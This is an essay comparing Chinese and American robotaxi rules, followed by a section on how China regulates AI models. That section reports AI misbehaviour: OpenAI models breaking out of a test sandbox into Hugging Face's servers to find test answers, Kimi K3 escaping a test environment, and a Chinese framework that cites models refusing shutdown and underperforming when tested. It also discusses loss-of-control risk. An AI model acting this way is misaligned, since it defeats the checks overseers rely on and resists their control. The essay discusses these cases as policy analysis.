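In 2024 about 1.2 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, or 0.75 per 100 million kilometres. At that rate, a fleet would average 1.8 deaths over 240 million kilometres, and would have none about one time in six. A record of no deaths over that distance is also compatible with a death rate two-thirds higher than the American average.

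Robotaxis would have to drive 400 million kilometres without a death to show that they are at least as safe as average American traffic. Baidu's total of 390 million is close to that, but a safety driver may have been on board for much of the distance to prevent fatal crashes. The coming Chinese standard uses an attentive driver as its benchmark. If such a driver causes half as many deaths as the average, the required distance doubles to 800 million kilometres. Proving Li's "ten times safer" from deaths alone would take 4 billion kilometres, which Baidu would need 29 years to drive at its rate of 34 million a quarter.

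A single death in 240 million kilometres would raise the upper limit on the death rate from 1.25 to about 2 per 100 million kilometres.

A company's death count also depends on which crashes it includes. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo that was not at fault, and a person died. A company that counts only the deaths it caused will have a cleaner record than one that counts every fatal crash its cars were in, and a fair comparison has to apply the same rule to human drivers.

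The formula also assumes that the cars stay the same and that deaths are independent of one another. Neither is quite true of robotaxis. Baidu drove some of its 240 million kilometres with software it has since replaced, and one bad update could cause several deaths in a week. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of how safe the cars will be next year than the formula implies.

The 0.75 figure is also American, and it includes motorways and country roads. Baidu's cars mostly drive in Chinese cities, so the right comparison is with people driving the same streets at the same hours.

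#### Injuries would settle it sooner

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so injury records can show much sooner whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers. Human drivers would have about 150 bodily injury claims in 240 million kilometres at the rate in the Swiss Re study. A fleet ten times safer would have about 15. These numbers are only a rough guide because Chinese roads and claims differ from American ones, but a difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

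Baidu's cars have therefore driven far enough to test its chief executive's claim. To do so, the company would need to publish the number of injuries, how it defines an injury, and the injury rate for human drivers in the same districts. Baidu must know how many people its cars have injured, at least in the crashes it noticed. Not publishing the number doesn't prove that it is bad, since Chinese companies have little reason to publish data that their competitors don't. But if Baidu's cars really were ten times safer, it would gain a lot by showing it, especially after Wuhan.

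### What the size of a fleet says about caution

Pony.ai and WeRide have about 5,000 robotaxis between them, and Baidu probably has one or two thousand. Together that is a little over one percent of the 500,000 robotaxis that Sidley's lawyers mentioned for 2030. Money, rather than strict regulation, explains much of why the fleets are so small.

Pony.ai told investors that depreciation, the car's loss of value over time, makes up about half the cost of running each robotaxi, according to National Business Daily. Pony.ai and WeRide both spent more on research in the third quarter than they earned in revenue. Pony.ai expects to generate spare cash once it has 40,000 to 50,000 robotaxis in China's larger cities, Beijing Business Today reported. Baidu's latest model cost 204,600 yuan when it was introduced in 2024. At that price, 40,000 cars would cost about 8.2 billion yuan, nearly seven times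 what Pony.ai now earns in a year. Pony.ai is trying to avoid this expense by having partners buy the cars.

Demand also limits fleet size. Huxiu points out that once a district has enough robotaxis, each new one takes some of its orders from the others. A company might then stop adding cars even if the city would allow more.

Permits still affect how fast companies expand. Huxiu, citing Caixin, reports that several companies expanded more slowly after the Wuhan breakdown. WeRide added about 475 cars in the latest quarter, a 26 percent increase, and sent about 200 of them to the Middle East. Chinese permits may explain those shipments, but WeRide earns over 90 percent of its robotaxi revenue abroad, so it had good reason to send cars there anyway.

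Baidu's 240 million driverless kilometres are good evidence that Chinese cities let companies remove the safety driver on a large scale, but they don't show how closely officials studied near misses.

Regulators also can't wait for proof of safety before they allow large fleets, because small fleets would take too long to provide it. A hundred cars at 200 kilometres a day would need 55 years to cover 400 million kilometres, while 10,000 cars would need 200 days. A cautious regulator could sensibly let a fleet grow in steps and check the injuries after each one, which is close to the purpose of the permit stages in Chinese cities. Outsiders can see the fleets grow, but they can't see the injury figures they would need to judge whether officials were right to allow it.

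## Chinese and American rules compared

In the United States, a carmaker certifies that a new model meets federal safety standards and can then sell it without government approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts afterwards if it finds a defect. Sidley contrasts this with China's "type approval", under which officials must review and approve each model before it goes on sale. American states decide who may operate driverless cars on their roads, so a robotaxi company deals with NHTSA about the car and with each state about the service.

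### Self-certification and recalls

The United States still has no federal standard for how well driving software must drive, partly because the law requires federal vehicle standards to be objective and specific. Anyone running the test must be able to tell whether a car passed. A maximum stopping distance meets that requirement, but China's ban on "unreasonable" risk probably would not. The requirement protects manufacturers from arbitrary decisions by officials, although it also makes it hard to write a test for skills such as merging into heavy traffic.

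Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* reported in July 2026 that the Trump administration was working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. The government is also removing old requirements, and in June it proposed to stop requiring brake pedals in highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. That change is sensible for a taxi in which nobody would use the pedal.

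When something goes wrong, the main federal tool is the recall. In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car in California hit a road divider and a sign. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), tiny rounding differences could make a diagnostic check wrongly indicate that the car had lost track of its position. The driving system shut itself off, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. Pony.ai corrected the code, and NHTSA accepted the fix for the three cars affected. Outsiders know far more about this one-car crash than about the hundred cars that stopped in Wuhan.

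### What Congress has done

A House subcommittee approved the SELF DRIVE Act by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her support and voted against it. The bill does not appear to have passed the House since.

Congress has found it easier to agree on excluding Chinese cars. In May the full committee approved the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which combines nearly a dozen proposals, including a ban on Chinese vehicles. According to Legis1, the only dissenting vote in the session was over the right to repair cars. On 3 December Dingell and three other members of Congress announced a House-Senate deal on such a ban, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026).

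Another House proposal would create a federal framework for driverless commercial vehicles such as trucks, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The states set the rules for now, but lawmakers are attaching measures like these to a large transport funding bill. Congress had a deadline of 30 September for that bill, and in mid-November campaigners were still petitioning Democrats to abandon it (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*).

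### California's permits and Texas's form

California has issued permits in stages for years, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) tightened the requirements on 28 April 2026. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a maker of ordinary-sized vehicles has to drive 50,000 miles (about 80,000 km) in each test phase and prepare a safety case. A robotaxi company also needs permission from the state's utilities commission. The new rules don't change the commission's requirements, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

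The two test phases add up to about 160,000 km. The five-car company in the Pingshan example would need 160 days to drive that far, compared with 33 days to meet Pingshan's own thresholds. Jiangmen and Longhua require more than California does.

Few companies get through all the stages. Thirty-six hold California permits to test with a driver, six have received permits to test without one, and only Waymo appears to run a commercial robotaxi service there.

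Texas had no such permits until recently. After robotaxis blocked emergency crews, the state tightened its rules, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). Since 28 May 2026 a company has needed authorisation to carry passengers or goods without a human driver. To get it, the company states in writing that its vehicles:

- can obey traffic law
- carry a recording device
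- comply with federal law
- can come to a safe stop if the system fails
- are registered
- are insured

It must also give the state police a plan that tells emergency crews how to deal with the cars.

Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, the state's DMV "shall approve" an application that meets these requirements, so officials can't refuse a company because they doubt its software. The authorisation is free and never expires, according to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* page. In September Tesla launched taxis without steering wheels in Austin, according to the Associated Press' *Tesla launches steering-wheel-free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026), and the Texas law did not require officials to test them first.

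Texas also forbids its cities to regulate automated vehicles. In California, San Francisco can object to a robotaxi service but can't block it. Its transport authority asked the state utilities commission in January 2023 to reject Waymo's citywide commercial service, but Waymo operates there today. A Chinese city can refuse the permit, so Shenzhen has more control over robotaxis than Austin or San Francisco.

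### How California halted Cruise and Waymo

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was once Waymo's main rival. In August 2023 the utilities commission let it run a commercial service around the clock. Within days its cars had blocked emergency crews, stalled at junctions and collided with a fire engine. At the time the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so it negotiated with Cruise, which agreed to halve its fleet.

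On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing them into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian about six metres. The DMV withdrew Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began. Cruise never regained permission to operate cars without a human driver, and General Motors later closed the robotaxi service.

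Under the new rules the DMV can limit a company's fleet size, area, speed or hours without stopping it completely. It restricted Waymo this way in November 2026. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past police cars holding back traffic in San Francisco. Starting 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from every freeway in the state, calling its driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard", according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the construction-zone incidents and that its cars had hit nothing.

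*California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo had already stopped its freeway rides in May because its cars were driving into construction zones. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles to change their software and resumed the rides in late July. The recall was supposed to fix the fault, but the cars drove into construction zones again within four months.

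After the November order, Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere, not only in California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that this affected five of Waymo's 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. California has no authority in other states, so pausing there was the company's own decision. Waymo's cars still make more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets. The freeway ban in California will last until the company shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem.

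### Remote staff and liability

California distinguishes a remote driver, who steers or brakes the car from elsewhere, from a remote assistant, who only sends it guidance. Remote operators must have held a driving licence for three years. The DMV has confirmed that a foreign licence counts, so a company may employ them abroad. In China, data rules make this difficult.

The strictest numerical limit in the American rules is that, since July 2026, companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. They must also direct their cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of an official's message. During the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, before these rules took effect, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call.

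The California DMV and the Assembly committee don't mention a minimum number of staff per car in their accounts of the rules. In Washington DC, a bill revised in November 2026 would let the city set such a ratio and cap each operator at 200 vehicles (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*). At Shanghai's lowest permitted ratio of staff to cars, Waymo would need about 1,290 remote officers on duty if all the cars it recalled were on the road at once.

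Texas treats the driving system as the car's operator and sends the traffic ticket to the company that holds the authorisation, which is close to Shenzhen's rule. California police can give the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, but it carries no fine. Injured people sue for compensation under ordinary state law, and a jury may award far more than a Chinese court would, as the driver-assistance case against Tesla suggests.

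The best argument for the American approach is that a company that expects to pay heavily for a death has a reason to test its cars whether or not an official checks them. The argument is weaker for a car that blocks an ambulance, because it may be impossible to show how much the delay harmed the patient.

### The five questions about caution

| Question | China | California | Texas | US federal level |
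|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a company need permission? | Yes, city by city and in stages | Yes, in stages and from two agencies | Yes, but officials must approve a complete form | No, unless the car breaks a federal standard |
| Who must prove safety? | Company declares and experts review; from July 2027, safety case and outside tests for new models | Company, through test mileage and a description of its safety case | Company, through a written statement | Maker certifies; agency must find the defect |
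| How much human backup? | One remote officer for one to three cars in Shanghai and Jiangmen | Qualified remote staff, 30-second response, no known ratio | A specialist whom emergency crews can reach, no ratio | No general requirement |
| How fast and widely can officials stop a service? | Within days in a city, within weeks nationwide | Within days, statewide, one company at a time | Usually after notice and time to correct | Nationwide recall, while cars may keep running |
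| Does the public learn of failures? | Seldom in detail | Often, with reasons | Partly, through federal reports and a complaints system | Yes for crashes, but not mileage |

China requires more approvals and more human backup than most American states do. It can also stop services over a wider area, and it tells the public less. California is the main exception among the states.

#### Permission

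California is about as strict as a Chinese city. It requires more test driving than Pingshan and less than Longhua, and a second agency must approve before a company can charge for rides. China is stricter in one respect, because a company has to start the approval process again in each new city, although some cities now accept each other's results.

Texas, Georgia and North Carolina all require much less. But most American robotaxi crashes so far have happened in California, which accounts for 1,352 of those reported to NHTSA since 2021, against 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas. Crash counts are a rough guide to where the cars drive, but they suggest that most American robotaxi driving has been under California's rules.

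#### Proof

California already has a safety-case rule, while China's does not take effect until July 2027 and even then may not cover robotaxis on trial permits. California's rule is less strict than it sounds, though. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, companies submit a description of the safety case rather than all the evidence behind it, and they may choose which technical standards to follow.

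China will add confirmation tests by outside laboratories, which neither California nor Texas requires. However, Sidley's lawyers found that the February draft of the Chinese standard covered Level 3 cars in much more detail than Level 4, and that most of its numerical limits applied to Level 3. A Level 4 robotaxi may therefore face vaguer requirements than a Level 3 family car that drives itself in traffic jams, and more will depend on the inspector. California probably requires a stronger written argument for a robotaxi's safety today, though China may require stronger evidence after 2027.

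#### Human backup

Chinese and American rules differ most clearly on staffing. Shanghai and Jiangmen set how many officers a company needs for its cars, so it can't save money by giving each officer 20 cars. California regulates what remote staff must know and requires them to answer within 30 seconds, which a company could manage with a small, well-organised call centre.

The Chinese rule isn't obviously safer. An officer with three cars may have nothing to do for hours and then react slowly. California tests whether somebody answers the phone, which is the result that matters to a fire crew. But a ratio guarantees spare capacity when many cars fail together, and without it calls can go unanswered for a long time, as with the 53 minutes on hold in San Francisco. Shanghai also requires staff to go to a stranded car within 15 minutes, where they can do things that can't be done by phone, such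 as moving a car that won't restart.

#### Stopping a service

After the power cut in San Francisco, the mayor called Waymo's chief executive, and Waymo updated its software. Three months later, after the similar failure in Wuhan, ministries froze the industry's expansion. In its June 2026 paper, the committee counted only two DMV actions against companies since testing began, those against Pony.ai and Cruise.

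Differences between the cases justify some of the gap. An outside event caused the San Francisco stoppage, and Waymo's cars eventually finished their trips, while some of Baidu's were stopped on elevated expressways for an hour or more. Still, no American official could have frozen the permits of every robotaxi company in the country.

Texas officials would have the hardest time suspending a company's authorisation. If they think a car is likely to cause serious injury, they must send the company their evidence and give it a reasonable period to fix the problem. If it doesn't, they issue a decision, which the company can have reviewed. The review can take another 20 days, and the suspension starts only when it ends. If the company then asks for a hearing and the state doesn't hold one within 60 days, the company automatically gets its authorisation back.

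In Texas, the department may suspend a robotaxi company immediately for not updating its paperwork, but suspending one over a dangerous car can take longer. Police can still enforce traffic law in the meantime.

Because of these protections, a company in Texas knows what it did wrong and how to get its permission back, while a company affected by a freeze in China may know neither. But the protections also prevent officials from acting first and working out the details later, which they may need to do when a fault affects a whole fleet.

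#### Telling the public

California's order against Waymo took effect on 11 November but became public only on 17 November, when a newspaper reported it, so American regulators don't always announce their decisions promptly either. After the report, a named official gave the dates, the places, the reason and the condition for lifting the ban. No Chinese ministry appears to have published any of these details about the 2026 freeze.

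The two countries' ordinary records differ even more. NHTSA's reports show 927 crashes of automated vehicles in the year before June 2026. Since 2021 they show 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths. No comparable Chinese count is public. California has also begun to collect mileage and reports of every car that gets stuck in a traffic lane, including whether several cars from one company stopped at the same time. It dropped its old reports on how often a person took over from the software because it found they were of little use for judging safety.

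Chinese officials may have equally good data that they don't publish, but Sidley also mentions allegations that the authorities censored reports of deadly crashes.

### Is China faster, is it lax, and should America loosen its rules?

China is not clearly deploying robotaxis faster than America. Together, the three big Chinese companies probably have 6,000 to 7,000 robotaxis, including some abroad, while Waymo alone had at least 3,871 by the summer. Waymo's half a million weekly trips are well above the 300,000 that Baidu reported for its best week. China has more large companies and more cities with services, so its industry may be broader. The claim that China is pulling ahead of America was probably already out of date when Congress held its hearings.

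Chinese robotaxi rules are not lax by American standards. Texas's rules are less strict, even after a recent tightening. China does require less disclosure, though people in Washington rarely mention this. Some of its mileage thresholds are also very low, particularly Pingshan's.

Strict permits didn't prevent Chinese companies from building large fleets or Waymo from becoming the leading American company, so it doesn't follow that America must loosen its rules. The Chinese companies grew while paying for remote officers and applying for one permit after another, and Waymo grew while operating under California's rules.

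That doesn't show that strict rules have no downside. Waymo might have grown faster without them, and it may have accepted California's rules because it is based there and the customers are rich. A supporter of the SELF DRIVE Act can also fairly say that fifty sets of state rules are a nuisance, but this is an argument for one national rulebook, which could include California's test phases and safety case. Some rules, like the one about brake pedals, should be dropped on their merits, regardless of what China does.

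### Do officials bend the rules for Chinese champions?

A sceptic could object that this describes Chinese rules only on paper. Baidu is one of the country's leading AI companies, and the government wants robotaxis to succeed. Officials with vague standards and unpublished procedures can be strict with outsiders and generous with favourites. Some evidence supports this objection. Wuhan let Baidu run driverless cars on fast roads after two years of complaints about stalled ones, and cities often confirm a company's own declaration that its cars are safe.

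The permit freezes are the best evidence that Chinese officials do not protect a national champion at the expense of everything else. Both affected Baidu, and the second took away much of its business in its most important city for at least four months. Officials who put Baidu first would have let it keep operating while they investigated. Regulators also stopped Pony.ai and WeRide from adding cars, although neither had caused the breakdown. This was harsher on the industry than anything an American regulator has done, since California restricted Cruise and Waymo but not their competitors.

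The reply has limits, because favours are often harder to see than a freeze. Outsiders can't tell whether an inspector approved a weak application, or whether Baidu got a second chance that a smaller company would not have had. Baidu was taking some passengers in Wuhan again by August, while Hello has no announced date for returning to Zhuzhou. The different treatment may be fair, because Hello's failure injured people and Baidu's did not.

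Favouritism more plausibly affects what officials publish. They have not publicly explained the cause of the Wuhan breakdown, which spares Baidu embarrassment and possibly lawsuits. Cruise lost its permit partly because regulators thought it had hidden part of a crash from them. Baidu may have told Chinese officials everything, but the public has heard almost nothing, so outsiders cannot distinguish this from a cover-up.

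## How far robotaxi rules resemble China's rules for AI models

Baidu runs a robotaxi fleet and a chatbot called Ernie, and it needs official approval before either can serve the Chinese public. Officials mainly ask whether the car can drive without hurting anyone, while their review of the chatbot has so far focused mostly on the text it produces.

### What each rule for AI models checks

Since March 2022, companies have had to file certain algorithms, such as the software that picks the next video in a feed, with the Cyberspace Administration within ten working days of launch. The rule applies only to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which shows what worried the officials who wrote it. Longterm Wiki's *China AI Regulatory Framework* counts more than 1,400 registered algorithms by June 2024.

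The Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, are stricter. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion needs a security assessment and a filing, and in practice must complete both before opening the service to the public. Under a technical document from 2024, the company wrote at least 2,000 test questions, drew 1,000 of them at random, and passed if at least 90 percent of the answers were acceptable. The 31 risks on the document's list were mostly banned political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights, and did not include a model escaping human control. English readers may expect tests for dangerous abilities because *anquan*, the Chinese word translated here as "security", also means "safety".

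The measures don't apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China. This exemption is the most important point in the comparison with cars.

Labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. AI-generated text, images, audio and video must carry a visible label where they could mislead people, and files must carry a hidden label in their metadata. These rules address one kind of misuse, passing off fakes as real.

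| Rule | Binding? | What it mainly checks |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing (2022) | Yes | Influence on public opinion |
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Yes | Content and training data |
| Labelling measures (2025) | Yes | Deception with AI-made content |
| Guidelines on AI agents (May 2026) | Official guidance | Whether people can stop an agent and recover from what it did |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | No | All of the above, plus cyberattacks and loss of control |
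| National AI law | Not yet passed | Still open |

Loss of control appears mainly in the framework. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, writes it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters story, TC260 wrote in the first version in 2024 that nobody could rule out future AI obtaining resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence.

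Two years after officials treated the danger as a possibility they couldn't rule out, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes it as something that has begun. AI already shows signs of speeding up its own improvement, according to the preface. A box in the document recounts industry reports of models that refused to shut down, deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment into real systems.

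The framework isn't law, but Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV News that regulators can still use it as a yardstick for companies. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would, noting that TC260 drafted a plan of standards only four months after the first framework. But the only finished standards they name are on labelling, and nothing mandatory on loss of control has followed.

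A national AI law could change that, and officials have repeatedly promised to speed up work on one. The justice minister said in March 2026 that work on AI legislation would move faster this year. A spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, said much the same on 31 July, according to TMTPost. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the agency, promised faster work on a "basic and comprehensive" law and on safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Caixin noted the next day that China still had no national law dedicated to AI.

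Wang also said that companies would get sector-specific transition periods and sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules). Developers and operators would have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, as reported in ifeng's *China Fits AI with a "Safety Valve"* (2026). If the duty to disclose becomes law and covers incidents inside laboratories, it would be a bigger change than anything in the 2023 measures.

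### Where the two sets of rules match

| | Robotaxis | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| When a company needs permission | Before a car drives itself on a public road, even for a test | Before a service opens to the public, but not for training or internal use |
| Trial zones | Named roads, areas and hours | Sandboxes by sector, promised |
| Standards written after trials | Trial rules in 2021, mandatory safety standard in 2026 | Interim measures in 2023, mandatory labelling standard in 2025 |
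| Halts after incidents | Permit freezes, local suspensions | Power to suspend a service; no publicly known halt over a dangerous ability |
| Published evidence | Permits, but no crash rates | Approved services, but no test results |

Chinese officials have regulated robotaxis and AI models similarly. They start with provisional rules, let companies operate under supervision, and write the mandatory standard once they have seen the results. They rely on filings that work like licences. The public learns who has approval but very little about how well the product did in its tests.

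Framework 3.0 also envisages layers of checks much like those for cars. In China National Radio's *What AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses On* (2026), a researcher at a state institute describes them as self-assessment by the company, verification by an outside body and spot checks by regulators. Carmakers will have to use an outside laboratory once the mandatory standard for automated driving applies, whereas outside assessment is optional for AI developers. According to the Reuters story, China hasn't proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies.

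China's rules for robotaxis and AI models differ most in when they start to apply. Pony.ai can't drive a new test car on public roads until the police have issued a plate for it. But an AI company can train a new model and let thousands of copies use its computers and write its code without the Cyberspace Administration's permission, as long as the public can't use the model.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, including a stronger one it had not released, could exploit security flaws. The models were not supposed to have direct internet access, but they found a way out and broke into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face to look for the test material. Zhong Yan's *Who Takes the Blame if AI Escapes Control?* (2026), a commentary on the website of the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, compares them to an exam candidate who climbs out of the hall to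 search the teacher's drawers for the answers. If a Chinese company had run the same test, the 2023 measures wouldn't have required it to get approval first. Laws against hacking would have applied only once the models had broken into someone else's servers.

The nearest Chinese case came a month later, when Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, got around the test environment of Britain's AI Security Institute. There is no public sign that Chinese regulators restricted the model or ordered other developers to check theirs, as the ministries did with robotaxi companies after the Wuhan breakdown. On 23 September, Zhou Li's *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (2026) still presented K3 as one of China's great successes. The cases differ because K3 didn't block roads and the test took place abroad. But a robotaxi that left its permitted area during a test would have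 caused trouble for its company even if it hit nothing.

### Six drafts on AI in cars

The draft guidance documents of November 2026 are the most direct link between the two regimes. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* lists their subjects:

- developing end-to-end driving models
- testing driving systems with an end-to-end design
- technical requirements and tests for AI-based driving systems
- assessing and governing the risks of AI in cars
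- information security of AI in cars
- data security of AI in cars

Like a chatbot, an end-to-end driving model is a large neural network that engineers train on examples (recordings of driving instead of text). So car regulators now have to judge a system by what it does without being able to read how it works, as chatbot regulators have had to do for years.

Robotaxis are in some ways easier to test than AI models. A tester can put a dummy child behind a parked van and see whether the car stops. After 1,000 such runs with different speeds, light and clothing, the tester has fairly solid evidence of how the car responds in that situation. Nobody can write a comparable set of tests for an AI agent with access to the internet, because it can take hundreds of small steps that no tester thought of. A car is also in one place at a time and can only steer, accelerate and brake.

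Cars also rarely behave better because they are being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars polluted less during emissions tests, but engineers had programmed them to. TC260's Framework 3.0 describes AI models that behave better during tests even though nobody programmed them to. This would undermine any standard that relies on a test before release.

The risk-governance draft is therefore likely to be more useful for AI models than the testing drafts. The questions of who may approve an update, who must report a strange failure and when to withdraw a system don't depend on whether the neural network steers a car or writes code. A ministry that learns to make carmakers answer them could ask AI developers such as Moonshot the same questions.

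Three things limit the connection between the robotaxi documents and China's rules for AI models. Compliance with the documents will be voluntary, even in their final form. They come from the automotive committee, while TC260 writes the framework for AI in general, so any lessons would have to pass from one bureaucracy to another. They also deal with cars that make mistakes, which is a different problem from AI systems that work around the people supervising them.

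AI officials have also been drawing on robotics and transport. Framework 3.0 has a new section on embodied AI, meaning AI that controls machines, and it lists transport as an area where a model's false output could injure people. It also describes how one machine's failure could cascade through a connected group and paralyse the whole system. That description closely fits the incident in Wuhan, where a hundred cars stopped. The car inspections that began in August already cover protections for AI in vehicles and in the cloud platforms that support them.

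### From restrained cars to restrained models

Someone who has read about China's robotaxi rules might draw a hopeful conclusion about its AI models. The argument goes like this:

1. China restrains robotaxis even though it treats them as a strategic industry.
2. It does so for the sake of safety.
3. Officials have the same motive, and similar tools, for the most powerful AI models.
4. They will therefore restrain those models too.

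#### How much the restraint cost

China restrained robotaxis by freezing permits in 2026, but the state gave up little by doing so. Pony.ai earns only about 1.2 billion yuan a year. The national AI fund alone is worth 60 billion yuan, according to an October headline in Caixin, and the government's "AI+" plan counts on AI to modernise much of the economy. Pausing new models for a few months might affect that plan, whereas pausing new robotaxis hardly does.

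Foreign competition also makes it riskier for China to hold back AI models than robotaxis. Waymo can't take Baidu's customers in Wuhan, no matter how long Baidu's cars are off the road. But on 13 September, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure. An official who believes this has a reason to want strong Chinese models soon, if only for defence.

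#### Whether the motive is safety

This step is weakest for robotaxis, because public anger explains the timing of the freezes better than injuries do. Officials also describe caution and speed as parts of one policy. In a single sentence reported by Xinhua, the industry vice-minister Xin Guobin promised on 21 October to be "prudent" about product-admission pilots for intelligent connected vehicles and to speed up large-scale demonstrations of automated driving.

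If officials act mainly to prevent disorder, they may miss the most important dangers in an AI laboratory. Unlike a robotaxi breakdown, a model copying itself unnoticed to an outside server would not block traffic, be filmed by passengers or draw complaints on the city's message board.

If a wish for control drives China's robotaxi rules, it may carry over to AI models better than a wish for road safety would. Sheehan and Singer write that the party fears AI could escape human control, and "therefore the party's" control. A government that doesn't tolerate independent newspapers has strong reasons of its own to prevent an AI takeover, even if its leaders care only about power. It is doubtful whether they would notice the risk in time.

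#### Plates, crashes and tests

Robotaxi regulators have unusually good tools. Every car has a number plate and sends its position to the city. A crash leaves visible damage, witnesses and usually a police report. Engineers have tested brakes and steering for a century, and regulators can compare robotaxis with human drivers. As a last resort, a car can be towed away.

Unlike a robotaxi, a model inside a laboratory has no licence plate, and officials may not know that it exists. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, cites a count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China, though only a handful of companies make the strongest ones. Tests for models are also immature. Wang Zhiwei, of the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre, said in September that China still lacked regular professional testing to detect poisoned training data and hidden backdoors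 in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards.

Chinese companies have also made recalls of AI models nearly impossible. Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, which Zhou names as the flagships of three leading developers, all have open weights, so anyone can download and run the complete model. If officials found that one of them could help a novice attack a power grid, they could order the company to take down its files and Chinese cloud providers to stop offering the model, but they could do nothing about copies abroad or on private servers. TC260 acknowledges in Framework 3.0 that nobody can update or repair every copy of an open model at once.

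Officials could require a permit for AI training runs above a certain size, much as they require plates for test cars, though the present rules contain nothing like this. They could enforce it because training a frontier model takes a large data centre with thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which the state can find.

#### What remains of the conclusion

Suppose a reader is 90 percent sure that China really restrains a strategic industry, thinks it 50 percent likely that safety is the main reason, and gives a 30 percent chance that officials have a similar motive and adequate tools for frontier models. The chance that all three are true is then about 14 percent. These numbers are only an illustration. China could also restrain its models for other reasons, including fear of losing power, so 14 percent isn't the chance that it will do so. But the robotaxi record is weak evidence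 that it will.

The robotaxi record is better evidence of how Chinese officials respond after something goes wrong. If a Chinese AI agent shut down a city's water supply, they would probably act within days, halt operations at more than one company and explain little, as they have done with cars.

### Growing concern, or control and growth first

The best recent evidence of concern is Qing Yuan's essay *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), published in *Qiushi* on 16 November 2026. It says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage on 27 November. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Matt Sheehan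 of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

The passage is a small part of the essay, which also covers deepfakes, attacks on infrastructure, autonomous weapons and the gap between rich and poor countries. The essay's proposals include red lines and human control at all times, but also "reasonable" room for industry to experiment. It doesn't ask Chinese companies to slow down. As jacquesthibs notes, some people may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

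Even so, the essay does not seem to be just talk for foreigners. *Qiushi* is a journal for party officials, and the warning agrees with Xi Jinping's call at the World AI Conference in July for measures to "forestall loss of control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects such statements as evidence that China would coordinate on AI. MIRI is an American research institute that wants an international halt to superintelligence development, so it has reason to look for a willing partner, but its quotations from Xi accurately show what he is prepared to say in public.

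Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that tracks Chinese work on AI safety, has documented growing interest in severe risks among Chinese experts. But its newsletter, AI Safety in China, also reported that a major think tank with ties to the state gave medium-to-low priority to the risk of very advanced AI escaping control. The think tank accepted that this could happen but thought it unlikely in the near future. Its report probably dates from late 2025, before the OpenAI and Kimi K3 incidents, and the think tank may judge the likelihood differently now.

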